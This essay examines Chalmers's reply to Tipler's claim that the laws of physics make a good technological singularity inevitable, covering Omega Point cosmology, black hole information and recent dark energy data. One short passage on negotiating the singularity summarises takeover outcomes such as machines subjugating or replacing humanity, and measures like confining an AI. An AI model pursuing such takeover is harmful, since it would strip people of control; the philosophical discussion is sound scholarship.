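# Chalmers's reply to Tipler on whether physics guarantees a good singularity

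## Chalmers's 2010 argument and Tipler's cosmology before they met

A technological singularity is a rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that people should take the possibility seriously. The journal then gathered commentaries on his article, including one by Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), Tipler claimed that the known laws of physics imply that a singularity will happen. He also claimed that it will be good, arguing that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would keep AIs from destroying humanity even if they wanted to. He added that no life of any sort can survive unless a singularity occurs.

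Chalmers answered all his commentators together later that year in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The paper gives Tipler two paragraphs, both about whether physics makes a singularity inevitable, and doesn't address whether it must be good. That is arguably the more important half of Tipler's claim, since anyone who believed it would have much less reason to worry about how superintelligence turns out.

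### Chalmers's argument

In 1965, before the idea was called the singularity, the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, broke this reasoning into separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the reasoning failed.

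He used three labels. "AI" is an artificial system that matches or beats the average person. "AI+" beats the cleverest person. "AI++", or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the cleverest person as that person stands above a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
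4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers kept these limits loose so that his conclusion would not depend on forecasts like that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI by 2030. In 2010, Chalmers himself thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

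Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine whose workings people will eventually be able to copy in enough detail, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. For the second, he reasoned that whatever method produces AI can probably be extended. The third depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that a given percentage gain in a designer's intelligence brings at least the same percentage gain in the intelligence of its best designs. He suspected that his case depended largely on this thesis, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators, including Tipler, had concentrated on it.

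Chalmers qualified his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create more intelligent ones. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest or ban the research because they decide a singularity would be bad. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. He did not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then amount to the trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. An upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, for instance, would make one of his premises false rather than count as a defeater.

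Chalmers's conclusion is therefore conditional. A worldwide ban on AI research could prevent anyone from ever building a superintelligence while leaving all three premises true. Tipler's claim allows no such exception. Chalmers also mentions physics as a limit on intelligence, whereas in Tipler's theory physics forces intelligence to grow without limit. Chalmers considers a runaway process in which speed and intelligence both go to infinity within a few years, and replies that relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, rule it out.

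### Negotiating the singularity

Chalmers used the phrase "negotiating the singularity" for the practical problem of how to improve the chances that an intelligence explosion goes well, given that one may be coming. He distinguished how good the resulting world would be for a particular person and those they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. The answers can differ. For example, the complete replacement of humanity by machines would plausibly be bad for us, but he saw a case that it would be good from the neutral standpoint, at least for someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity. He left open whether a singularity would be good or bad overall.

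Chalmers surveyed possible precautions. Designers might constrain an AI internally, through its abilities or values, or externally, through its relations with people, for example by confining it to a virtual world. He doubted that they would always be able to do so, because competing companies and armies have reasons to skip anything that slows them down.

If every sufficiently rational system were bound to behave well, nobody would need to choose an AI's values carefully or lock it up. Tipler claims in his abstract that AIs will not destroy humanity, but Chalmers's list of bad outcomes also includes machines subjugating humans. A proof that ruled out only extermination would still leave much of the work on AI values and confinement to do.

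### The symposium

The exchange began with a conversation at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference. In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed there that Chalmers's lecture on the singularity would suit a special issue. Awret became its guest editor, and enough commentaries arrived to fill two issues. Tipler's appeared in the first.

Among the contributors to the 26 articles, Chalmers counted nine philosophers, eight AI researchers and one physicist, Tipler. About four articles wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely: those by Tipler, Kurzweil and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. About eleven more leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright.

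Chalmers also sorted the articles by subject, and put Tipler's among the twelve or so that dealt mainly with whether a singularity, or AI at all, will happen. He listed only three under negotiating the singularity, and Tipler's was not among them, although its title includes "inevitable goodness". Awret's introduction describes Tipler's argument from physics and also mentions his view that an intelligence explosion has to rest on honest agents, because good science requires honesty.

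### Two singularities and some physics

Chalmers admitted that his "singularity" might not be one in the strict mathematical and physical sense. In physics, a singularity is a place where some quantity, such as density, becomes infinite. A universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would end in a final singularity. Tipler's work involves both this cosmological singularity and the technological one, which makes him easy to misread. Danaylov's (2013) interview, *Frank J. Tipler*, covered the two as separate topics.

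Even when Tipler wrote about a technological singularity, he did not always mean what Chalmers meant. In *But We Shall All Be Changed*, a short essay for the website Edge, Tipler (2009) defined it as the day when people create a human-level artificial intelligence. Chalmers calls that "AI", and its creation would satisfy only the first premise of his argument.

Four further ideas come up constantly in Tipler's cosmology.

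*Unitarity* is the rule of quantum mechanics that a system's present state determines its past and future states. Information is therefore never destroyed, even when it is scrambled. In principle, the smoke and ash of a burnt letter still determine what was written on it.

In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes slowly lose mass through radiation, a process called *black hole evaporation*. He originally reasoned that complete evaporation would destroy the information inside the black hole, which would violate unitarity.

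An *event horizon* is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer. The edge of a black hole is a familiar example. A universe whose expansion accelerates forever also has event horizons, because sufficiently distant regions recede too fast for their light to reach the observer.

A *closed universe* has finite space that curves back on itself, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. Such a universe can expand forever if it has a large enough cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that drives expansion. Popular accounts used to say that a closed universe must eventually collapse, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in his lecture notes, *PHYS771 Lecture 20*, that this ignores the cosmological constant.

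### The Omega Point as a conditional

Tipler's theory began as a reply to a question from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had asked whether life could last forever in an open universe, one with infinite space and endless expansion. Dyson concluded that it could, on a finite store of energy, if life can adapt to ever colder surroundings in the way he assumed. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, also insisted that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence, an idea Tipler later took much further.

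In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan (*Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, 2024), Tipler named Dyson's paper as his inspiration. He had wondered about the opposite case, a closed universe that ends in a final singularity. He decided that life there could survive only if it spread through the whole universe and took control of it. Event horizons would make that impossible because they permanently cut regions off from one another. In the geometry that Roger Penrose devised for such boundaries, a universe without event horizons ends in a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point.

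Tipler presented the first technical version of his cosmology in *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986). He asked what the universe would have to be like for anyone to build a true universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Such a machine must store and process infinitely many bits before time runs out, and Tipler derived that this is possible only in a closed universe that ends in a single point. This is a necessary condition, and the result gives no reason to think that our universe meets it or that anyone will build the machine. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a 2002 guide to research on the far future of the universe, lists Tipler's paper as the basic one on the link between astrophysical evolution, information theory and intelligent communities. The later claims should not obscure the standing of this early work.

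Tipler brought the theory to a wide audience in 1994 with *The Physics of Immortality*, in which the universe eventually becomes an immense computer able to resurrect the dead. Internet Infidels' *Critical Notice* reports that some readers wondered whether the book was an elaborate joke, though the reviewer treated it as serious. The book's argument was still hypothetical. Tipler told Horgan that he had "merely investigated the consequences" of intelligent life surviving to the end of time, so a reader could accept every step while believing that life will die out.

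### The Omega Point as a proof

Black holes prompted the change around the turn of the century. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler, Graber, McGinley and colleagues (2000) constructed a model universe that ends before any black hole has time to evaporate. While the universe expands, its black holes look just like ordinary ones. The model showed that such a universe is mathematically possible.

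Tipler's short 2001 paper, *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, starts from two propositions: black holes would evaporate completely if the universe lasted for ever, and unitarity always holds. Tipler concludes that the universe must end, and he argues from entropy that it must end without event horizons. He holds that such a collapse is extraordinarily improbable unless something steers it, so life, which the paper equates with "intelligent computers", must be there to steer it.

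Tipler's 2001 paper argued for life's survival, which he had taken as a starting assumption in 1994. But he presented the paper as an exploration of what follows if Hawking's result and unitarity are both correct, and anyone who doubts that the two really conflict can reject the argument's first step. He also wrote only that life must "almost certainly" be present near the end, which is a weaker claim than the word "proof" suggests.

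Tipler refers readers to a long 2005 article in *Reports on Progress in Physics* for the full mathematics. He keeps the hedge in the version he later posted online, *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (Tipler, 2007). He writes there that horizons must disappear near the final singularity, and that this is "likely only if" life continues all the way into it. That high probability may be enough for a forecast, but not to make the outcome a law of nature.

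Tipler had dropped this caution by the time he wrote for a more general audience. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) writes, "I do not assume life survives to the end of time," and says instead that survival follows from the laws of physics. He also explains how life could do so. As a closed universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes ever more negative, and because the total energy stays at zero, the energy available for use grows without limit. If life steers the collapse so that light can circle the universe again and again, there is time for infinitely many circuits, and infinitely many experiences, before the end.

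By then astronomers had found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which Tipler had expected to happen only during the collapse. He conceded that permanent acceleration would make his theory false. He proposed that our descendants will cancel the acceleration by converting matter into energy on a vast scale, which they will do anyway for fuel. Because they cannot travel beyond about 10 billion light years, he argued, other species must be doing the same elsewhere, roughly one in each region of that size. He also reported an objection from the astrophysicist Martin Rees, that many physicists do not accept Hawking's proof that the complete evaporation of a black hole would violate unitarity. Tipler answered that those physicists still have to explain how information gets out of a black hole, and that every solution but his requires new laws of physics.

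Tipler's proof does not establish when AI will arrive. In his 1994 book he put the total lifetime of the universe at between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> years, and he still defended that range in the later article. A need for superintelligence near the end of that span does not imply that it will arrive "within centuries", as Chalmers put it. When Tipler predicted in 2009 that he would live to see human-level AI, he argued from computing power and did not mention the collapse of the universe. He also had "grave doubts" that people would develop the technology, because fewer students were choosing physics and birth rates were falling. Chalmers would have called these defeaters. They are compatible with Tipler's proof only if they would delay AI without preventing it, and a deadline of 10<sup>17</sup> years allows for a very long delay.

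## Tipler's 2012 derivation from physics and Chalmers's objections

In the abstract of his 2012 commentary, Tipler claims to derive the singularity from quantum mechanics, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. Chalmers boiled the derivation down to a single paragraph. With some details filled in from Tipler's earlier articles, it goes like this:

1. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would have time to evaporate completely.
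2. Complete evaporation would violate unitarity, which is impossible. So the universe must stop expanding and collapse first.
3. Event horizons near the end of the collapse would force the universe's entropy towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot decrease, so there are no event horizons.
4. A universe without event horizons must be closed, and it must go through an infinite series of Kasner crushings.
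5. No unintelligent process could produce this series.
6. No carbon-based life could survive so close to the end.
7. So artificial intelligence must exist, and physics requires a singularity.

Tipler had been making the first two steps since 2001. The next two depend on an entropy limit and an unusual way for space to collapse.

### The Bekenstein bound

Entropy measures how much information it would take to specify the exact microscopic state of a system. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published a limit on it:

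S ≤ 2πkER/ħc

Here S is the system's entropy, E is its energy and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it. Boltzmann's constant is k, the reduced Planck constant is ħ and the speed of light is c. For a kilogram of matter inside a sphere one metre in radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> bits.

In his long 2005 article, Tipler applies this limit to the whole universe as it collapses. If there are event horizons, he takes R to be the radius of the horizon and finds that the universe's entropy can be at most a constant times the square of the universe's radius. As the radius shrinks to zero, so does the limit. But the radiation left over from the Big Bang already contains a great deal of entropy, which can't disappear under the second law, so the limit would eventually fall below the entropy already there.

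Without horizons, R is the radius of the entire universe, and the calculation gives the opposite result. A universe that collapses unevenly has energy in its distortion, or shear. The density of this energy grows as R<sup>−6</sup> while the volume shrinks as R<sup>3</sup>, so the total energy grows as R<sup>−3</sup>. Multiplying by R gives an entropy limit that grows as R<sup>−2</sup>, so the universe can hold four times as much entropy each time its radius halves. Tipler concludes that the bound and the second law can both hold to the end only if there are no event horizons.

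Bekenstein later accepted physicist Raphael Bousso's reformulation of the bound, which does not force entropy to zero near a final singularity with horizons. Tipler reports this but says that Bekenstein's original version was correct. Bousso's version creates no contradiction with the second law, so anyone who prefers it has no reason to accept step 3 as it stands.

Tipler has another route. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, he points out that assuming there are no event horizons would explain how information gets out of black holes, and he would then need neither the bound nor the second law. But the absence of horizons would then be a proposed solution to a puzzle rather than a consequence of the known laws.

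### Kasner crushings

In the simplest case, a closed universe collapses at the same rate in every direction. The collapse then ends before light can keep every region in contact with every other. In 1921 the mathematician Edward Kasner found a solution to Einstein's equations in which space changes at different rates in different directions. A closed universe near its end can behave like this for a while and then switch to a different set of rates.

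Let t be the time left before the end. In Kasner's solution, lengths in three perpendicular directions are proportional to t<sup>p₁</sup>, t<sup>p₂</sup> and t<sup>p₃</sup>, where the exponents satisfy two conditions:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and p₁² + p₂² + p₃² = 1

As the end approaches, a direction shrinks if its exponent is positive, stretches if the exponent is negative, and stays the same if it is zero.

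| Exponents | What happens when t falls to a thousandth of its value | How far light can still travel around the universe |
|---|---|---|
| (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | One direction stretches tenfold and two shrink to a hundredth | A limited distance in every direction |
| (1, 0, 0) | One direction shrinks to a thousandth and two stay the same | Unlimited circuits in the shrinking direction, a limited distance in the other two |

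The last column comes from a short calculation. In a brief time dt, light travels a distance c dt. In a direction with exponent p, this distance is a share of the way around the universe proportional to dt/t<sup>p</sup>, where t is the time left before the end. If p is less than 1, the shares from a time T before the end until the end itself add up to a finite total proportional to T<sup>1−p</sup>/(1−p), so light can go only a limited way around. If p equals 1, the total is the integral of 1/t, which is infinite. Each circuit then uses up the same fraction of the time remaining, so there is always time for another.

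A (1, 0, 0) collapse flattens the universe and connects it in only one direction. Connecting all of it requires the universe to collapse in one direction for long enough, then in another, and so on without end. Tipler describes light going around the universe "first in one direction, and then another", infinitely often. *The Physics of God and the Quantum Gravity Theory of Everything* (Redford 2011), a long defence of Tipler's theory, also describes collapses in alternating directions and adds that life would get usable energy from the temperature differences they create.

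This fits the energy calculation in Tipler's 2005 article. Because the exponents add up to 1, the volume of space is proportional to t, and the shear energy density grows as 1/t², which is the same as the R<sup>−6</sup> rate that Tipler uses. But Chalmers writes of Kasner crushings, while Tipler writes in that derivation of infinitely many "distinct manipulations", a result he credits to the physicist Charles Misner.

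### Why Tipler brings in intelligence

Tipler combines three results to argue that this could not happen by itself. The cosmologist John Barrow had found that the collapse of a closed universe is chaotic, so tiny differences in its shape become large ones later. Malcolm MacCallum had shown that closed universes ending in a single point have "measure zero" among the possibilities, so getting one by chance would be like hitting one exact point on a board with a dart. Tipler also cites work by the mathematician James Yorke to argue that a chaotic system is likely to enter such a state if, and only if, someone intelligently manipulates it. Chaos makes this easier because a small nudge can have a large effect.

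There is a problem here that Chalmers doesn't raise. If the laws of physics rule out every universe with event horizons, nobody should treat ours as a random draw from a collection that includes such universes. Our universe might have started in a state that leads to the right kind of collapse without any steering.

Tipler answers that an unguided universe would evolve towards an infinitely improbable state, which the second law forbids. If life guides it, the same outcome becomes the most probable one, because life needs it to survive. But Tipler also argues that, under unitarity, the future determines the past as much as the past determines the future, and he uses this to explain why intelligent life evolved against enormous odds. If the end of the universe can determine its history so that life evolves, it is hard to see why it couldn't also determine that history so that the collapse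 needs no guidance from life.

The argument against carbon-based life is that temperatures rise without limit during the collapse, so life has to move its information into something that can withstand any amount of heat. Redford suggests that minds would eventually run on elementary particles, storing information in waves.

### What Chalmers wrote in reply

In his second paragraph on Tipler, Chalmers said that he lacked the expertise in physics to assess the argument, but he named three claims that he expected most physicists to question: that black hole evaporation violates unitarity, that the universe must end in collapse, and that a universe with an initial singularity or a final collapse must be spatially closed. He gave no reasons for doubting these claims and did not say that they were false.

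Chalmers lists these doubts without ranking them, but the first matters most because Tipler's argument for collapse and much of his case for a closed universe start from the claim about unitarity. In his 2001 paper, Tipler infers from the universe's finite lifetime that space is closed, and leaves ruling out some other possible shapes to later work.

By 2005 Tipler had two further arguments against an infinite universe. The first uses an estimate that a proton takes 10<sup>122</sup> years, on average, to turn into a tiny black hole and evaporate. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many protons, so one of them would do this almost at once and violate unitarity. The second is that infinite space always has event horizons, which he thinks he has already excluded. Someone who believes that black holes can evaporate without destroying information has no reason to accept the proton argument,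 and also loses Tipler's main reason for expecting a collapse.

Chalmers then questioned the last two steps of the derivation as he had summarised it, raising objections that would stand even if every claim about physics were correct. He wrote that an intelligence that was neither artificial nor carbon-based could presumably produce the Kasner crushings as well as AI could, and that nothing Tipler had said ruled out an AI at or below the human level producing them. Chalmers thought it would still be a strong conclusion that the laws of physics require non-carbon-based intelligence, but that this "falls short of requiring a full-blown singularity."

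### Does the intelligence have to be artificial?

Tipler equates life with "intelligent computers", but this doesn't answer Chalmers. If anything that processes information counts as a computer, then so does a naturally evolved creature that isn't based on carbon, even though nobody built it. If only manufactured machines count, Tipler has assumed what he needed to prove.

Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. Whatever it was made of, a natural, non-carbon creature would face the same rising heat and would have to keep moving its mind into new materials as the old ones failed. After rebuilding itself many times, it would be artificial in at least one ordinary sense, even if its distant ancestors had evolved.

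Uploaded humans, people whose brains have been copied into computers, are a more realistic test. Redford expects them to do much of the work of colonising space. In his account, both AIs and the transformed minds of naturally evolved species will travel in ships weighing about a kilogram, probably starting before 2100. An upload is not carbon-based, and Chalmers treats brain emulation as one way of making human-level AI. So uploads would satisfy the requirement for artificial intelligence without anyone having to design a mind from scratch, provided that they could keep moving to hardware that survives the heat. But a faithful copy of a human brain is only about as intelligent as the original, so uploads make Chalmers's other objection more pressing.

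### Does it have to be more intelligent than people?

Before Chalmers wrote, Tipler had already published claims that could be used to answer him. His 2005 article argues that life has to observe the universe before each manipulation and that every observation creates at least one bit of entropy, so infinitely many manipulations create an infinite amount of entropy. The system life is trying to control becomes more and more complex, and the information life stores must grow without limit to keep up. *The Varieties of Crackpot Experience* (2009), a hostile blog post, quotes another version of this argument, in which Tipler says that "an infinite number of nudges" makes the complexity of the universe increase without limit.

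In 2024 Tipler told Horgan that future life "will have to diverge in intelligence in order to survive", and that its existence is equivalent to the creation of a universal computer. He was explaining how to test his theory and did not mention Chalmers. But if he is right, no AI that stays at the human level could do what his theory requires of future life, and neither could an upload unless it kept expanding its mind far beyond anything human.

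Later in the interview he gave a different reason why superhuman AI is necessary: ordinary humans cannot exist in a universe smaller than the Planck length, about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. This is a reason to have a different body, but not a reason to be more intelligent.

The argument from complexity is better, but it doesn't justify the step from information to intelligence. Showing that life must have the power of a universal computer doesn't show that it must be intelligent, because a universal computer can be a very simple device attached to an unlimited memory. Chalmers made a related point in reply to another commentator, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, noting that systems with the same basic computational power range from mice to Einstein. That point also applies to Tipler's argument, though Chalmers did not make the connection.

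Controlling something complicated does not always require understanding it in detail. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without tracking the air molecules. The method for controlling chaos that Yorke and his colleagues published in 1990 measures a system and makes small, well-timed corrections, which a simple automatic controller can do. Tipler assumes that life must understand the universe to control it. If repeated measurement and correction would be enough to control the universe, Chalmers's objection succeeds.

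Tipler could reply by appealing to speed. Infinitely many manipulations have to fit into a finite time, so whatever carries them out must work faster and faster. In his answer to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, Chalmers thought that a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would come close to AI++. So if steering the collapse takes even human-level understanding, the AI doing it near the end would probably count as superintelligent by Chalmers's own standard. His objection is therefore stronger for AI well below the human level than for human-level AI that can run at any speed.

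### The missing timetable

Even if Tipler can answer all of this, his argument would show only that AI++ will exist near the end of the universe, not within centuries. Chalmers did not say this to Tipler, but he made the point about time to the economist Robin Hanson, who had called Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time element. At three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which would take them to AI+ at best. This reply is much stronger against Tipler, because his universe lasts at least 10<sup>17</sup> years.

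If anything, Tipler's physics implies a long wait. In 2005 he considered a reported change in a constant of nature which, on his assumptions, would give the universe a lifetime of about 10<sup>12</sup> years. He favoured a much longer lifetime, partly because he thought life would need the time to move its information into a heat-resistant medium. His theory contains one earlier deadline, because life that started on Earth must leave before the Sun engulfs the planet within 6 billion years, but that is no reason to expect AI this century. When Tipler wrote in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that human-level programs should exist "within a century or so", he cited the opinion of most computer experts.

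The derivation also does not establish whether superintelligence arrives quickly, as it must in a singularity. A single civilisation could slowly add to its memory for a hundred million billion years and have all the intelligence it needed by the final collapse, without a singularity.

The AI at the end also doesn't have to descend from us. Tipler's argument requires only that some intelligent life be there. Even if there is roughly one intelligent species per region, as he estimates, a replacement would have an immense amount of time to evolve in ours if humans died out. Tipler cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the odds of intelligence evolving on a planet with single-celled life are below one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. But Tipler believes that the laws of physics made it happen here despite those odds, and nothing in his derivation rules out their doing so again.

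## What has happened to the disputed physics since 2012

Chalmers named three physical claims that he expected most physicists to question, but he left that to them. Since 2012, theorists have made progress on whether black hole evaporation violates unitarity, and two surveys have recorded physicists' views. Astronomers have also gathered new evidence about whether the universe will collapse and whether space is closed.

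### Black holes and unitarity

Tipler argues by elimination that unitarity requires a collapsing universe. Hawking's calculation, unitarity and an endless universe can't all be right, and he rejects the endless universe. To justify that choice, he has to rule out every alternative, and physicists take three seriously: the information escapes in the radiation, survives in a remnant, or is lost.

In 1993 the physicist Don Page worked out how the entropy of a black hole's radiation would change if information escapes. Suppose a black hole consists of 100 quantum bits in a definite overall state and releases them one at a time. After n bits have left, the entropy of the radiation is roughly n or 100 − n, whichever is smaller. It rises to 50 bits at the halfway point and then falls to zero by the end, when the radiation contains everything that was in the black hole. Physicists call this rise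 and fall the Page curve. In Hawking's calculation, the entropy keeps rising to 100 bits.

For a long time they could get the falling half only by assuming unitarity. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington and, independently, Ahmed Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield derived it from calculations about gravity. In the rule that came out of this work, the entropy of the radiation is the smallest of the values that this formula allows:

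S = kA/4ℓ² + S<sub>matter</sub>

Here A is the area of the boundary of a region called an island, which lies mostly inside the black hole, and ℓ is the Planck length. S<sub>matter</sub> is the entropy of the radiation and the island's contents taken together. At first the value is smallest with no island, and the entropy rises as Hawking calculated. Later a large island gives a smaller value, because the particles inside it are the partners of those in the radiation, and counting both together cancels most of their entropy. The remaining entropy is roughly proportional to the area of the black hole's horizon, which shrinks to zero.

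This weakens Tipler's reply to Rees that every solution but his own requires new laws of physics. The 2019 calculations combine gravity and quantum theory in ways physicists already used. They rely on simplified models, many with fewer dimensions than our universe or with an artificial reservoir to collect the radiation. They also don't show how any particular piece of information gets out. But Tipler needs Hawking's original result to be a proof, and it is now much harder to treat it as one.

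Tipler has a better case against remnants. If evaporation stopped at about the Planck mass, 0.02 milligrams, the remnant would have to hold whatever information had not escaped. Under the Bekenstein bound, an object with the mass and radius of a Planck-mass black hole could hold about 18 bits. The remnant of a black hole that started with the Sun's mass might need to hold something like 10<sup>77</sup>. Chen, Halper and Afshordi (2025), in *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, raise a similar objection based on the holographic principle, according to which the area around a region limits the information inside it. They add that information loss also conflicts with this principle.

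Experiments have confirmed unitarity, as Tipler says in arguing against information loss, but none has involved an evaporating black hole. A black hole with the Sun's mass would take about 10<sup>67</sup> years to disappear.

### What physicists believe

Chen and colleagues surveyed people at a conference on black holes in Copenhagen in August 2024. Of 151 registered participants, 85 returned the questionnaire. The main results exclude anyone who ticked more than one answer to a question, leaving 77 votes on black hole information. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to a much wider group through the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, and 1,675 people responded between July and September 2025. Anyone could fill in the online form, so the respondents were not a random sample of physicists.

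| What happens to the information? | Copenhagen | Big Mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes in Hawking radiation | 27% (21 votes) | 30.5% (508 votes) |
| It survives in a remnant | 26% (20) | 23.7% (394) |
| It is lost | 22% (17) | 18.8% (312) |
| Other | 14% (11) | 10.4% (173) |
| No opinion | 10% (8) | 16.6% (276) |

Afshordi and colleagues give the Copenhagen figure for information loss as 18.8%, but the original paper's vote count was 17 out of 77, or 22%. Even including people who ticked several answers, it was 18 out of 92, or 20%. The Big Mysteries figure is exactly 18.8%, so someone probably copied it across by mistake.

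Chalmers's guess looks fairly accurate, though that depends on what counts as questioning the claim. In the larger survey, 54.2% thought that information survives, but some of those who chose remnants might agree with Tipler that *complete* evaporation would destroy it. Only the 30.5% who chose Hawking radiation clearly reject Tipler's premise. Those who chose loss agree with him that evaporation violates unitarity, but disagree that unitarity always holds. Tipler's inference has less support than his premise, since about 73% picked one of the three answers that allow the universe to last forever without contradiction. Neither survey offered Tipler's own answer, that the universe ends first.

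### Dark energy and collapse

When Chalmers wrote, the standard model of cosmology attributed the accelerating expansion to a cosmological constant, which would drive it forever. Dark energy is the general name for whatever causes the acceleration, and it need not be constant. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. To test for change, they usually fit

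w = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>a</sub>(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today.

In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from Arizona, presented evidence that dark energy is weakening. The team combined its own data and measurements of the cosmic background radiation with each of three collections of supernovae (exploding stars), and the strength of the evidence varied with the collection. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that it ranged from 2.8σ to 4.2σ, and that all three collections gave 3.2σ or 3.3σ after researchers recalibrated the supernovae. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

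The significance fell most in the collection that had given the strongest result. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) reports 3.2σ after recalibration, down from 4.2σ, with odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) merged two of the collections into a sample of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.1σ to 3.3σ, depending on the statistical method. Their Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra flexibility, only weakly favoured changing dark energy.

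The hint that dark energy changes over time does not depend on supernovae alone. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined the full six years of Dark Energy Survey data with data from DESI and the cosmic microwave background. They found evidence for changing dark energy at 3.0σ with everything included and 2.6σ without supernovae. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) also reported that the survey's final results don't quite fit the leading theory. A team at Yonsei University went further in 2025, suggesting that the expansion of the universe isn't accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that claim.

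Experts remain divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the DESI result. The cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the team misinterpreted its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke. The team puts the odds against a fluke at 50,000 to 1, which corresponds to slightly more than 4.2σ. At 3.2σ, the odds would be about 700 to 1.

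Even if dark energy is weakening, it doesn't follow that the universe will collapse. Abbott and colleagues' best fit is w<sub>0</sub> = −0.82 and w<sub>a</sub> = −0.63. If that trend continued until the universe had doubled in size, w would be −0.19 and the expansion would no longer be accelerating. But expansion can slow down without ever stopping. In a flat universe it stops only when the total energy density reaches zero, so dark energy would have to become negative, not just fade, to cancel out the matter.

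Some models do have this feature. In 2025 Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted the new data with a very light particle field and a negative cosmological constant. In their best fit the universe collapses when it is about 33 billion years old, roughly 20 billion years from now.

Such a collapse would make Tipler right that the universe ends before its black holes evaporate, but it would not support his reason. The collapse would result from a particular field and a particular constant, and with a slightly different constant the same universe would expand forever, with black holes still in it. The collapse would also not require intelligent life to do anything. Tipler expects life to cancel the acceleration, but the weakening that DESI may have detected began billions of years before there were people. He would have to attribute the weakening to other civilisations or accept that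 it happened naturally.

Neither survey included a question on whether the universe will collapse. In the Copenhagen survey, 38% attributed the universe's accelerating expansion to a cosmological constant and 16% to a field that changes over time. In the larger survey, which followed the 2025 DESI results, those figures were 24.0% and 25.9%. So fewer physicists may now be sure that expansion will last forever. But Tipler claims that the universe *must* collapse, and a physicist who thinks only that it might collapse still has reason to question his claim.

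### Does a collapsing universe have to be closed?

The Friedmann equation relates the expansion rate of the universe to what it contains:

(H/H<sub>0</sub>)² = Ω<sub>m</sub>/a³ + Ω<sub>k</sub>/a² + Ω<sub>Λ</sub>

H is the expansion rate and H<sub>0</sub> is its present value. Ω<sub>m</sub> and Ω<sub>Λ</sub> are the present densities of matter and the cosmological constant, in units of the critical density. Ω<sub>k</sub> is 1 − Ω<sub>m</sub> − Ω<sub>Λ</sub>, which is zero in a flat universe and negative in a closed one.

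Take a matter density of 1.3 and a cosmological constant of −0.3. They add up to 1, so this universe is flat. Its expansion stops when

1.3/a³ − 0.3 = 0

which gives a³ = 1.3/0.3, or a ≈ 1.63. Gravity and the negative constant both pull inwards, so the universe then collapses. With a realistic value for H<sub>0</sub>, its whole history lasts about 53 billion years. Our universe has quite different contents: Camilleri and colleagues get a matter density of 0.310 from supernovae alone, assuming flat space and a constant dark energy. But the example is enough to show that a universe can collapse without being closed. The first term of the equation also grows without limit as a goes to zero, so a flat universe can begin with a singularity too.

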